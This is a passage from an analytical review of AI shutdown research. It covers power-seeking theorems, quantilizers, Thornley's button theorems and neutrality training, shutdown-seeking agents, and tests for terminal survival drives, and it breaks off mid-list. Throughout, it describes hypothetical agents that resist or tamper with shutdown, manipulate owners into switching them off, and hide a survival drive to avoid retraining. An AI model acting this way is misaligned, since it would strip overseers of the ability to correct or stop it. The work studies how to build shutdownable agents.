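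A decision rule is "retargetable" if, roughly, swapping the utilities of the outcomes can redirect the agent's choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. For any such rule, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, the utility assignments that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for satisficers that choose uniformly at random among the acceptable options, for agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn options, and even for agents that minimise utility. A further theorem covers any rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options.

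The result for agents that minimise utility suggests that survival here has little to do with wanting to survive. Averaged over the six assignments, the maximiser and the satisficer both survive two times out of three because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

A satisficer that accepts shutdown whenever it is good enough falls outside these theorems, because it treats shutdown differently from other options with the same expected utility. If Pac-Man followed this rule, with death in place of shutdown, he would die in four of the six cases and survive in two. The theorems therefore don't show that every satisficer tends to avoid shutdown, only that a "good enough" standard isn't enough to prevent this if the agent chooses blindly among the acceptable options. For example, if a robot that had finished a delivery had one way to shut down and 99 ways to stay on, all good enough, and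 chose among them at random, it would shut down 1 per cent of the time.

But that figure depends on how we count the options. Thorstad makes this objection to the earlier theorem for optimal agents, and expects many of his criticisms to apply to its extensions. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that's right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it's wrong because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, then counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either.

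Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about real agents by considering what they would do if their utilities were swapped. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. In his 2024 paper, he adds that we need to know what designers are likely to produce when they use some judgement.

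Turner and Tadepalli discuss training using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A weak learning algorithm can't get its agent out of the first room, whatever the reward. One that explores well can train an agent to stay or to leave, depending on which items earn points. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect by changing the reward. That seems plausible, but an algorithm that can produce many goals won't necessarily produce them equally often. It could just as well make it easier for designers to train an agent that accepts shutdown.

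### Choosing at random from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces the design, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution, which says how likely each action would be if some trusted source were choosing. The distribution could come from a record of what human assistants do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the assistants would do. If q is 1, it imitates the assistants, and as q approaches zero it becomes more like a maximiser.

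A quantilizer divides the base probability of each action in the top fraction q by q, and gives all other actions zero probability. According to the post *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that no other method achieves a higher expected utility for a given limit on how far an agent may raise the probability of any action. The same limit restricts harm that the designers failed to foresee. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer can do at most ten times as much harm on average as the assistants would.

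Suppose one human assistant in 1,000 ignores a request to stop. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 then resists shutdown with a probability of at most 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 1 per cent, even if resisting is the best action for getting the coffee delivered. With q at 0.001, the limit rises to 100 per cent and offers no protection. Even a robot with only a 1 per cent chance of resisting each request has about a 63 per cent chance of resisting at least once over 100 separate requests.

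Finishing the job makes little difference to this agent, because it has no standard to meet and ranks actions without considering how much better one is than the next. If resisting shutdown is still the top action after the delivery, the robot resists just as often as before, even if the margin has shrunk from 0.07 to 0.009. So how easy the robot is to switch off depends mostly on the base distribution.

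*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal of quantilizers with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if you don't trust any particular apple. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers quantilizers only if the base distribution gives every option the same probability, which is a poor choice if most options involve the agent staying on. A distribution based on the behavior of people who nearly always stop when asked would be much better, though people may have little experience of the situations an advanced agent would face.

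### Aiming for a range

A standard of "at least 0.90" still allows an agent to aim for 0.99. The SatisfIA project, which designs agents that don't maximise, instead gives the agent an "aspiration", a value that its expected result should match or a range it should fall within, so overshooting also counts as failure.

In the project's simplest algorithm, the aspiration is a single target for the expected total that the agent achieves over a task. The algorithm works as follows:

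1. For each situation and action, calculate the highest and lowest expected total that the agent could still reach.
2. Pick one action that would reach the target or fall short of it, and one that would reach it or overshoot.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the target.
4. Once the result is known, set a new target for the new situation, so that the overall average stays the same, and repeat.

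The project proves that the expected total will equal the target if the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target was achievable. This alone doesn't make the agent safe. An agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could do so in expectation by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. But there are usually many policies that meet the target, so the agent can choose a safer one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent uses performance and safety criteria to choose among them.

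In the corridor, a robot with a target of exactly 0.95 would have to resist shutdown about 43 per cent of the time, since 0.43 × 0.99 + 0.57 × 0.92 is about 0.95. With a target range of 0.90 to 0.95, always accepting shutdown would meet the target, while always resisting would overshoot it. The robot could still resist occasionally, so the safety criteria would have to rule that out.

After the delivery, whether the robot has a reason to survive depends on whether the task is over. In the project's basic model, a task ends when the agent reaches a final state, and the agent is then inactive until it gets another one. It loses nothing if it is switched off then. If the task continues and the robot could still take the cup away, its chance of success is now 0.99, above the range's upper limit of 0.95. It might then have a reason to stay on and put the coffee at risk, to lower that chance. Raising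 the upper limit to 1 would prevent this, but it would also make it acceptable again for the robot to always resist shutdown in the corridor.

The 2024 paper's design suggests a possible solution, because an agent can have aspirations for several measures at once without combining them into a single score. The robot could aim for a coffee probability between 0.90 and 1 and, separately, for zero refusals to shut down. It could then accept shutdown both in the corridor and after the delivery, and a higher chance of coffee would not make up for a refusal. If accepting shutdown in the corridor left only a 0.85 chance of coffee, no policy would satisfy both aims, and the designers would have to decide which one to relax.

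## What does an agent do when it has no reason to go on?

If all five premises of the completion argument hold, the value of staying on is exactly zero. The coffee robot doesn't resist when its owner reaches for the off switch, but it doesn't help either. If a chair is blocking the owner's way, the robot has no reason to move it.

Once the robot's goal no longer favours any option, its choice may depend on the order in which its program considers them, as a satisficer's may when several options are acceptable. A robot that has learned by trial and error may instead act out of habit. Training changes behaviour through differences in reward, and there are none after the delivery, so the robot may keep doing what it learned to do while carrying a full cup, such as swerving around people who step in front of it. Someone trying to reach its off switch could easily mistake this swerving for a wish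 to survive.

A tiny incentive can also determine whether the robot stays on. It switches off if it is penalized one millionth for each minute of electricity it uses, and stays on if it slightly values temperature readings. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses this sensitivity to distinguish indifference from a "preferential gap", which is another way of lacking a preference. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer one of them if it is improved even slightly, whereas an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. For example, someone torn between two careers would probably be just as torn if one employer offered an extra pound a year.

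Stuart Armstrong proposed building indifference to shutdown into an agent from the start, by adding a correcting term to its utility function so that the expected utility of shutting down always equals that of staying on. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) objects that such an agent would act as if shutdown were impossible, and so would have no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. The coffee robot has the same weakness once it has finished its task, since it would have no reason to repair a loose off switch.

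### Where zero lies on the reward scale

Whether a reward-maximising agent is indifferent to survival after its task depends on whether its future rewards would be positive, negative or zero, which may seem a harmless detail. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. They treat death as a reward of zero for ever, so it is worse for the agent than a life of positive rewards and better than a life of negative ones.

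If the coffee robot gets a reward of r at every step after the delivery and the discount factor is 0.99, staying on is worth r + 0.99r + 0.99²r + ... = r ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100r.

| Reward per step after the delivery | Value of staying on | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | To stay on |
| 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −0.01 | −1 | To be off |

If delivering the coffee earned a reward of 1, the robot in the first row can gain as much from staying on afterward as it did from the delivery. Yet the three reward schemes could differ only by a constant added to every reward. Adding 0.02 to each reward in the last row turns a robot that seeks shutdown into one that preserves itself.

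Adding a constant to a utility function never has this effect, because it raises V(on) and V(off) equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Adding a constant to the rewards, however, raises V(on) and leaves V(off) at zero, because the agent receives rewards only while it is running.

Programmers often subtract a little reward at each step to make an agent hurry. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per step and a robot is ten steps from the desk. If it can switch off straight after the delivery, bringing the coffee is worth about 0.81, so it delivers the coffee and then switches off. If it can't switch off after the delivery, the penalties continue forever and bringing the coffee is worth about −0.10. It would then do better to shut down in the corridor without delivering the coffee, which is worth zero.

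Adding a constant to the reward at each step makes no difference if every training run lasts the same number of steps, because it adds the same total to everything the agent could do. Two robots could therefore learn identical behaviour even if one received only positive rewards and the other only negative ones. Their designers couldn't tell from that behaviour whether either robot would prefer to be shut down, and the robots may have learned nothing that determines this.

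### Thornley's theorem about the button

Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His first theorem covers a situation in which the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These options change only the probability of a press. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

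- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next in each case and judging its present options accordingly.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- It is indifferent when probability moves between two prospects that it finds equally good.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
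- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and to get the button pressed if it prefers what happens when someone does.

An example with invented probabilities for the coffee robot illustrates this. The probability that someone will press the button is 0.5 if the robot does not interfere, 0.1 if it tries to prevent the press and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. The table gives the expected utility of each option.

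| Robot | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corridor (on 0.90, off 0) | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Faulty cup holder, better robot waiting (on 0.40, off 0.90) | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Coffee delivered, with certainty and for good (on 1, off 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving the button alone can be as good as the other options, but never better. Once the robot has achieved its goal, it has no preference about the button, so the theorem doesn't predict what the robot will do.

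Thornley's second theorem implies that such ties are rare among useful agents. He imagines an agent that discovers facts and, between lives of the same length, prefers the one with more facts. Six possible short lives (with zero to five facts) and six possible long ones make 36 pairs of one short life and one long one. If the agent can always rank two options or treat them as exactly equal, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of life to the other, so by the first theorem it has a reason to interfere with the button.

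The first theorem assumes that tampering uses no resources. Thornley's third theorem drops that assumption and shows that any agent with even a little patience will, in some cases, accept a worse result early to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent, the worse the early result it will accept. Patience also makes agents useful for long jobs, so designers can't simply remove it.

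Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down, which can change what an agent prefers. His dog, for example, would rather eat something it picks up on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he asks. A request can also warn an agent that carrying on would do harm. And an agent that cares what people want won't be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button after they have asked it to stop, so the third condition fails.

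Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that developers could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. Strength is hardly a problem once an agent has achieved its goal, since it then gains nothing from tampering and even a slight dislike is enough to deter it. But the dislike still has to be general, because the robot must recognise forms of tampering it never encountered in training, such as persuading the owner to go home early.

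### No preference between long lives and short ones

Thornley proposes giving an agent many preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, instead of making it indifferent to shutdown. Such a coffee robot would prefer ten minutes of operation that ended with coffee on the desk to ten minutes that didn't. It would have no preference between either of these and any twenty-minute life. These are preferential gaps, so a little extra coffee in the longer life wouldn't make the robot prefer it.

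Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. (The chances needn't be exactly equal.) To train this, they put an agent through many runs of the same small task and reduce its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin is:

0.9^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, n is how many earlier runs had the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. The coin is worth c, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of earlier runs each length would have had if the agent had divided them equally. With two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long one in seven of ten runs gets 0.81 times the normal reward for choosing it again and 1.23 times for choosing the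 short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can in the time available.

Thornley and colleagues tested this on simple agents in gridworlds, small mazes made of squares. In the main one, a run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. There are coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent can reach the most valuable one only in a long run. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each, and scored them on two measures:

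| Measure | Ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (1 means choosing each length half the time) | 0.199 | 0.9945 |
| Usefulness (share of available coin value collected, given the length chosen) | 0.936 | 0.900 |

An agent that chose the short run about 3 per cent of the time would have a neutrality score of 0.199. A score of 0.9945 means the agent split its choices about 46 to 54. The new agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary ones. In a second maze, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one run length offered ten times as much reward as the other, though a score of 0.5 allows a split as uneven as 11 to 89.

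These agents stepped on the delay button about half the time, which doesn't sound safe. Thornley and colleagues reply that outside a maze, actions usually only change the odds of living longer, and that an agent that chooses at random how long to live shouldn't accept a loss to change those odds. That would be like deciding to flip a coin and then paying to have it weighted. If resisting shutdown always involves some loss, the agent won't resist.

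That last condition needs care when the agent has finished, because a robot with nothing else to do may lose nothing by resisting. With no preference either way, it would then choose at random between resisting and giving way. But even a small loss from resisting is enough to make it give way to its owner. Suppose the robot that likes temperature readings had no preference between lives of different lengths, so the extra readings in a longer life wouldn't count. Fighting over the switch would use up a period in which it could have taken a reading. That would make a life of any given length slightly worse, so the robot would leave the switch alone.

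The analogy with the weighted coin is plausible, but it is a prediction about how advanced agents would generalise. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the training to more complex reinforcement learners and to language models. According to the LessWrong version, the language models were tested in a situation unlike their training, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. They did so in 5 to 20 percentage points fewer of their answers than models trained with a conventional reward. This is an improvement, but a fully neutral agent would never make such a trade.

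### What neutrality loses

Thorstad argues that agents trained this way do worse at their jobs. He compares them to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and who ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Likewise, the neutral agent does its best in whatever time it has but ignores that it could get more.

In the main maze, an agent that always delays the end can collect the coin worth 3. An agent that delays it half the time collects 3 when it delays and 2 when it doesn't, an average of 2.5. If the coin worth 3 were worth 300 instead, the average would be 151, which is 149 less than the agent could have collected. As Thorstad says, the loss can grow without limit. As a share of what the agent could have collected, the loss can't exceed half if there are only two lengths and the agent chooses them equally often.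 If it chose equally often among ten lengths and all the coins were in the longest, the loss would be 90 per cent.

The usefulness scores don't measure this loss, because they compare each agent only with the best it could have done in the length it chose. The same limit applies to a later result that seems to answer Thorstad. Cullen and colleagues found that, on mazes held back for testing, their neutral agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher for usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. This suggests that the neutral agents had learned to find coins in unfamiliar mazes, but not that they collected more coins in total.

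Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding total coins would train agents to prefer longer lives. Whether the loss matters outside mazes depends on how often an agent has to act to keep running. A Mars rover with no preference about how long it ran might not recharge its battery, if running flat counted as shutdown. The only loss would be unfinished work, so a rover that had finished exploring would lose nothing.

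### Making shutdown the goal

The second half of Thornley's theorem seems to describe another failure, in which an agent tries to get someone to press its shutdown button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building such agents on purpose. The agent's only final goal would be shutdown, and people would block its way to that goal until it had done something useful. The coffee robot would bring coffee because its owner had promised to switch it off afterwards. It would have an instrumental reason to stay on only while staying on brought shutdown closer.

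They claim this has three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as computer use below some threshold and train the agent by rewarding it whenever it pressed its own off button.

Second, the agent would be less likely to go on checking and guarding its result, because it can't do either once it has shut down. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because if it is thinking, it knows it hasn't shut down. Before shutting down, an agent that feared a failed attempt might try to disable everyone who could stop it from trying again. But Goldstein and Robinson think that simply trying to shut down would usually be more reliable, since people would fight back against being disabled. They are less confident about an agent that wants to shut down only temporarily, because it might first set up defences against anyone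 who could permanently disable it while it was off.

The third benefit is a tripwire. If designers fear that an agent will learn to hack, they can put its off button behind security that only a skilled hacker could break. An agent that learned to hack would use the skill to switch itself off, which would alert its owners that it could hack.

Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that an agent which wants to be off will manipulate people into switching it off. The coffee robot may pour coffee over the office printer because that gets it switched off faster than delivering the coffee. Such a robot would be harmful, useless because people keep switching it off, or both. Thornley and colleagues add that the agent might do serious harm while trying to make sure nobody could ever turn it on again.

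Goldstein and Robinson answer that this is a problem with the agent's surroundings, which designers can correct after each failure because an agent that fails this way ends up off. They suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, in which people cut the agent's computing power until it can do very little but isn't yet off. If shutdown is worth 1 to the robot and the discount factor is 0.9 per minute, a delivery that takes ten minutes is worth about 0.35. Ruining the printer takes one minute and is worth 0.9 if someone then switches the robot off immediately. If a slow shutdown adds an hour, ruining the printer is worth less than 0.002, so the robot delivers the coffee.

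This works for misbehaviour that stops when the agent loses its computing power. It doesn't cover harm the agent has already set in motion, such as a program released to keep causing trouble until someone switches the agent off. The reply that designers can try again also holds only if each failure is small enough to survive. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it might be impossible to design good surroundings for a superintelligence. They also accept that the proposal could make agents less useful, and suggest using shutdown-seeking agents mainly to test the development process before building agents with other goals. That avoids the loss of usefulness, but the agents people actually use would then lack the tripwire.

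### When the steps towards shutdown pay

Even an agent trained to shut down might learn to stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a reward meant for a final goal is also given for the steps towards it. This can happen when a system learns its rewards from people's choices, because people often choose something for what it will lead to. If Alice picks vegetables for her health, an assistant may conclude that she likes the taste.

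Their model has three states. The agent starts in a state with no reward, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then passes through a middle state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the start. With a reward of 100 at the goal and an average wait of 100 steps, an agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives the middle state a value of 5, staying there earns 5 per step by that measure, and repeating the cycle earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays in the middle state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this sort has the same result in their model if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely.

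Something similar happened with a real agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to get the key it needed to complete the level. Completing the level would have ended the game and its rewards, but the agent never got that far because it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical case of shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, and its learned reward also covers steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to collect more of those rewards. For example, a robot might get 1 for pressing its off switch and 0.03 for each step towards it. With a discount factor of 0.99, pacing back and forth in front of the switch is worth about 1.5, so the robot never presses it. If the robot also lost 0.03 for each step away, pacing would be worth only about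 0.015, and it would press the switch. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best, but their method requires designers to know which rewards are for progress, and they may not know this when a system has learned its rewards from people's choices.

The training that Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoids the obvious form of this mistake because it rewards the agent for pressing the button rather than for approaching it. But they worry about a related mistake, in which the agent learns to maximise the number of times it shuts down and so has a reason to make sure someone always turns it back on.

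Marklund and colleagues describe their agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, which seems too strong. The pacing robot stays on to collect rewards that never run out, and it would press the switch if those rewards stopped. An agent that valued its survival for its own sake would still have a reason not to press it.

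## How would an agent that values survival for its own sake differ?

A terminal survival drive is a final goal of continuing to exist or operate, whether or not that achieves anything else. An agent can have this goal without fearing death, just as the coffee robot can aim to put coffee on a desk without being thirsty.

### Survival in the utility function

*Persistence Signal Detector (UCIP)*, Christopher Altman's 2026 software project for detecting such drives, starts from the same distinction between agents whose objective includes continued operation and agents that find it useful only for some other objective. To write this down, let alive(t) be 1 if the agent is running at step t and 0 if it isn't, let r(t) be its task reward at that step, and let γ be the discount factor.

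- An agent that cares only about survival maximises the expected value of alive(0) + γ·alive(1) + γ²·alive(2) + ..., which is its discounted time alive.
- A purely instrumental agent maximises the expected value of r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + ... Survival doesn't appear in the sum, so it matters only as a means.

A mixed agent adds the two sums together, with some weight on its time alive.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, approaches the drive from the other side and defines what it means to lack one. Take two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is operating. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair, the difference in its utility equals the difference in how well it achieves its goal:

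U(on) − U(off) = G(on) − G(off)

If the left side is larger, the excess is a terminal survival drive, and if it is smaller, the agent prefers to be off. The definition works only if G excludes survival. If an engineer counted "keep running" among the goals that G measures, the definition would classify an agent that cared only about running as indifferent to survival.

Mao believes that self-preservation is the root of misalignment and that an indifferent AI would have no motive to resist shutdown. But the coffee robot satisfies the equation while it is in the corridor, even though staying on is still worth 0.9 to it there. Mao handles this with a separate constraint that stops the system from including its own existence in its reasoning about means. Without that constraint, a robot with no survival drive can still resist shutdown strongly until it has finished its task.

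### Why finishing a task leaves the drive alone

An agent that values survival without limit has a maintenance goal, "always on", and delivering coffee does not complete it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's future time is always worth 10 periods, just as an endless series of cups was always worth 10.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares the two kinds of agent formally, using variants of the idealised learner AIXI. The survival agent gets a utility of 1 at every step at which its program matches the original, and 0 otherwise. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it always has about 100 units of utility at stake, because the window moves forward with it. The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the step when it achieves its goal, which it can do only once, and 0 at every other step. Each step of delay halves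 the value of success, so success after a delay of three steps is worth 0.125. Once the agent has succeeded, it has nothing left to gain.

Their survival agent wants its program to stay unchanged, which isn't quite the same as wanting to run. The difference doesn't show in their model, because an outside computer always executes the stored program, but it would show with a robot in an office. A robot that wants to keep running has a reason to avoid a year in a cupboard but might accept a software update, while one that wants its program unchanged might accept the cupboard and resist the update. A test for a survival drive therefore has to specify whether it threatens to stop the agent or to change its program.

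An agent that values survival for its own sake can also lose its reason to survive. A robot that wants only to be running until the end of the year has no reason to stay on from 1 January. Even a robot that always values survival may let itself be shut down if that serves something it values more.

### A robot with both reasons

As before, the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, which has a 0.9 chance of delivering it if it stays on and no chance if it's off. Suppose the robot also values each period of operation at 0.02 for its own sake, or 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 over the whole future. The table gives the value of staying on, assuming the robot is certain of the delivery and nothing can undo it.

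| Robot | In the corridor | After the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Purely instrumental | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Survival only | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the corridor, the instrumental robot and the mixed robot both resist shutdown if resisting loses them less than 0.9. An experimenter could tell them apart there only by setting the loss between 0.9 and 1.1, which would require knowing very precisely how much each robot values coffee. After the delivery, any loss between 0 and 0.2 would tell them apart.

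The drive could be visible earlier if the owner always switches the robot off on delivery. If late coffee is worth less, the mixed robot still hurries, because delivering now gets it 1, while waiting one period gets it 0.02 + 0.9 = 0.92. But if the coffee is worth as much whenever it arrives, waiting gets it 1.02, and the same will be true in the next period, so the robot keeps putting off delivery. An experimenter could therefore compare how long the robot takes when delivery leads to shutdown with how long it takes when it doesn't. If the robot might never finish, somebody else can complete the goal by bringing the coffee.

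### Offering shutdown once the work is done

This suggests a simple test. Researchers could give two identical agents a task that can be finished, then announce a shutdown to one midway through the task and to the other after it has finished. Each agent could resist the shutdown at a small loss. Agents that value survival only as a means to their goal should resist only midway through, while agents that value survival for its own sake should resist in both cases.

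This test is a case of a more general method for working out why an agent does something. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, destroying Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Another of their examples is a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. If the robot still resists when the coffee is guaranteed, the coffee was not its only reason.

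The method can also show when a task is only a means to survival. A robot that cares only about survival might fetch coffee because its owner scraps idle machines. If the owner promised to keep it running regardless, the robot would stop fetching coffee.

Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana" once, and it started hinting about a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints when the user's first message already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the message mentioned an apple instead. These are single conversations about a trivial goal, with no threat of shutdown, but they show that a language model can stop pursuing a goal once it is achieved.

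In another of their conversations, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It is much more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to the danger than that the model had been translating in order to teach the user. Telling a model that its task is complete could also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its goal, so a third group of agents should be told that somebody else's task is complete.

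The loss from resisting has to be above zero but not too large. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test reveals what an agent intends if the agent acts optimally in every altered situation and picks one action over another only when it is strictly better. The second condition fails for a robot that has no preference after the delivery and keeps swerving around people out of habit. A small loss, say 0.05, gives it a reason to stop swerving. But if the loss is 1, the mixed robot resists in the corridor, where it has 1.1 at stake, and does not resist after the delivery, just as a purely instrumental robot might behave with a smaller loss.

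### What could mislead the test

A purely instrumental agent could resist after finishing for several reasons:

- It may doubt its result. With a residual doubt of 0.01, checking is worth at most 0.01, so a loss of 0.05 is enough to rule this out.
- It may want to guard the result, which can be worth much more, as with the robot that had a tree to protect for ten years. The experimenter can use a deadline goal, such as coffee on the desk at noon, and run the test in the afternoon, when neither checking nor guarding can change anything.
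- It may have other unfinished goals, including ones nobody knows about.
- It may expect more tasks. The assistant with a standing aim to be useful had 4.05 at stake while it was idle.

The last two are harder to exclude, because the experimenter can't list goals that nobody has noticed. One way around this is to offer the agent a choice between permanent shutdown and running permanently in an empty room, with no sensors, tools or requests, at a loss of 0.05. A robot that wanted temperature readings or more errands would gain nothing there and should choose to be off. The mixed robot would still gain 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 by running. The test works only if the agent believes the offer. If the assistant with 4.05 at stake gave even a 2 per cent chance to the requests resuming, idling would be worth about 0.08 to it, more than the 0.05 loss, so it would choose the room. An agent whose other goal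 is simply to think would also choose the room.

An agent with a survival drive could also give way:

- It may be obedient. If doing as its owner asks is worth 0.3 to the mixed robot, that outweighs its drive. The experimenter can remove the request and let the battery run down, with a charger nearby and no instructions about using it. A robot that has finished its work and still spends effort on recharging shows that it values something about staying on.
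- It may not believe the threat. The shutdown in the middle of the task checks for this. If a robot with its coffee undelivered doesn't resist either, then giving way afterwards says very little.
- It may be hiding the drive, because agents that resist get retrained.

Concealment is the hardest of these to deal with. Mao uses the term "suppressed teleological frustration" for a system that appears calm about its own end but still prefers to continue. What the system says is not reliable evidence, because training can easily change it. In Mao's own experiment, further training on 500 synthetic examples shifted all five measures of a model's language toward accepting its end. Hiding the drive benefits the agent only if it has a future, so it has much less reason to pretend when it believes a shutdown is permanent. It still has a reason if it suspects a test or cares about copies of itself that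 will keep running.

Unlike the coffee robot, language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who don't want to die. Mao thinks that current models' self-preservation is most likely a pattern inherited from that writing, whereas Chin attributes it to goal-directed activity and denies that it comes from a survival instinct. A model imitating a frightened character might resist shutdown whether or not its task was done, so it would look like an agent with a survival drive, at least as long as the scene resembled a story. Repeating the test in dull administrative language would help to distinguish imitation from a survival drive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the published evidence and concludes that instrumental self-preservation cannot yet be distinguished from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario's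 design.

### Can behaviour alone tell the two apart?

Altman argues that avoiding shutdown, protecting memory and keeping options open can all arise from either kind of objective, so the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. The best theoretical support for this comes from Ring and Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box", a mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent will use it to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. From then on, it loses reward only if something changes its program. In the special case they analyse, the only other program it could become always sets the reward to 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is unchanged. This is also the survival agent's utility function, so the two agents behave the same way despite having different goals.

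This happens because the agent can always get more reward, so it never reaches a finished state in which it could be tested. Ring and Orseau seem to overstate the case when they say that their goal-seeking agent would also become a "mere" survival agent. That agent would use the box to show itself whatever observations count as success, and it would have no reason to survive after the last of them.

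An experimenter who can change the surroundings can tell even the reward-seeking agent apart from the survival agent. If the box breaks permanently and the reward stays at 0 whatever the agent does, the reward-seeking agent no longer has a reason to protect its program, while the survival agent has as much reason as before.

Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, supports this more generally. An observer who watches an agent in a single fixed environment can't identify its true rewards, but one who can freely change what the agent's actions lead to can reconstruct them as fully as is theoretically possible in a small number of experiments (Amin and Singh, 2016, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

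In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can recover the rewards of an agent that has an incentive to keep its choices somewhat random, but only up to an unknown added constant. The observer needs to see the agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. The constant can decide whether an agent seeks shutdown or avoids it, as with the coffee robot's rewards after its delivery. The solution is to treat "off" as a state with its own reward. The constant then applies equally to being on and being off, so it doesn't change the difference between them, which is the survival drive. An observer whose records stop when the robot goes off can't make that comparison.

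These results assume an agent that pursues fixed rewards in a known way and doesn't act differently because someone is watching. Under these assumptions, Altman's point holds if the experimenter observes the agent in only one setting, but not if the experimenter can vary the setting.

### Altman's measure

Altman's alternative, the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, looks for the drive in what the project calls latent structure. Its central measurement has three steps:

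1. Record the agent for 100 steps. Each step gives seven numbers, covering its position, its action, its reward, a safety signal, how close it is to its goal and whether it is still running.
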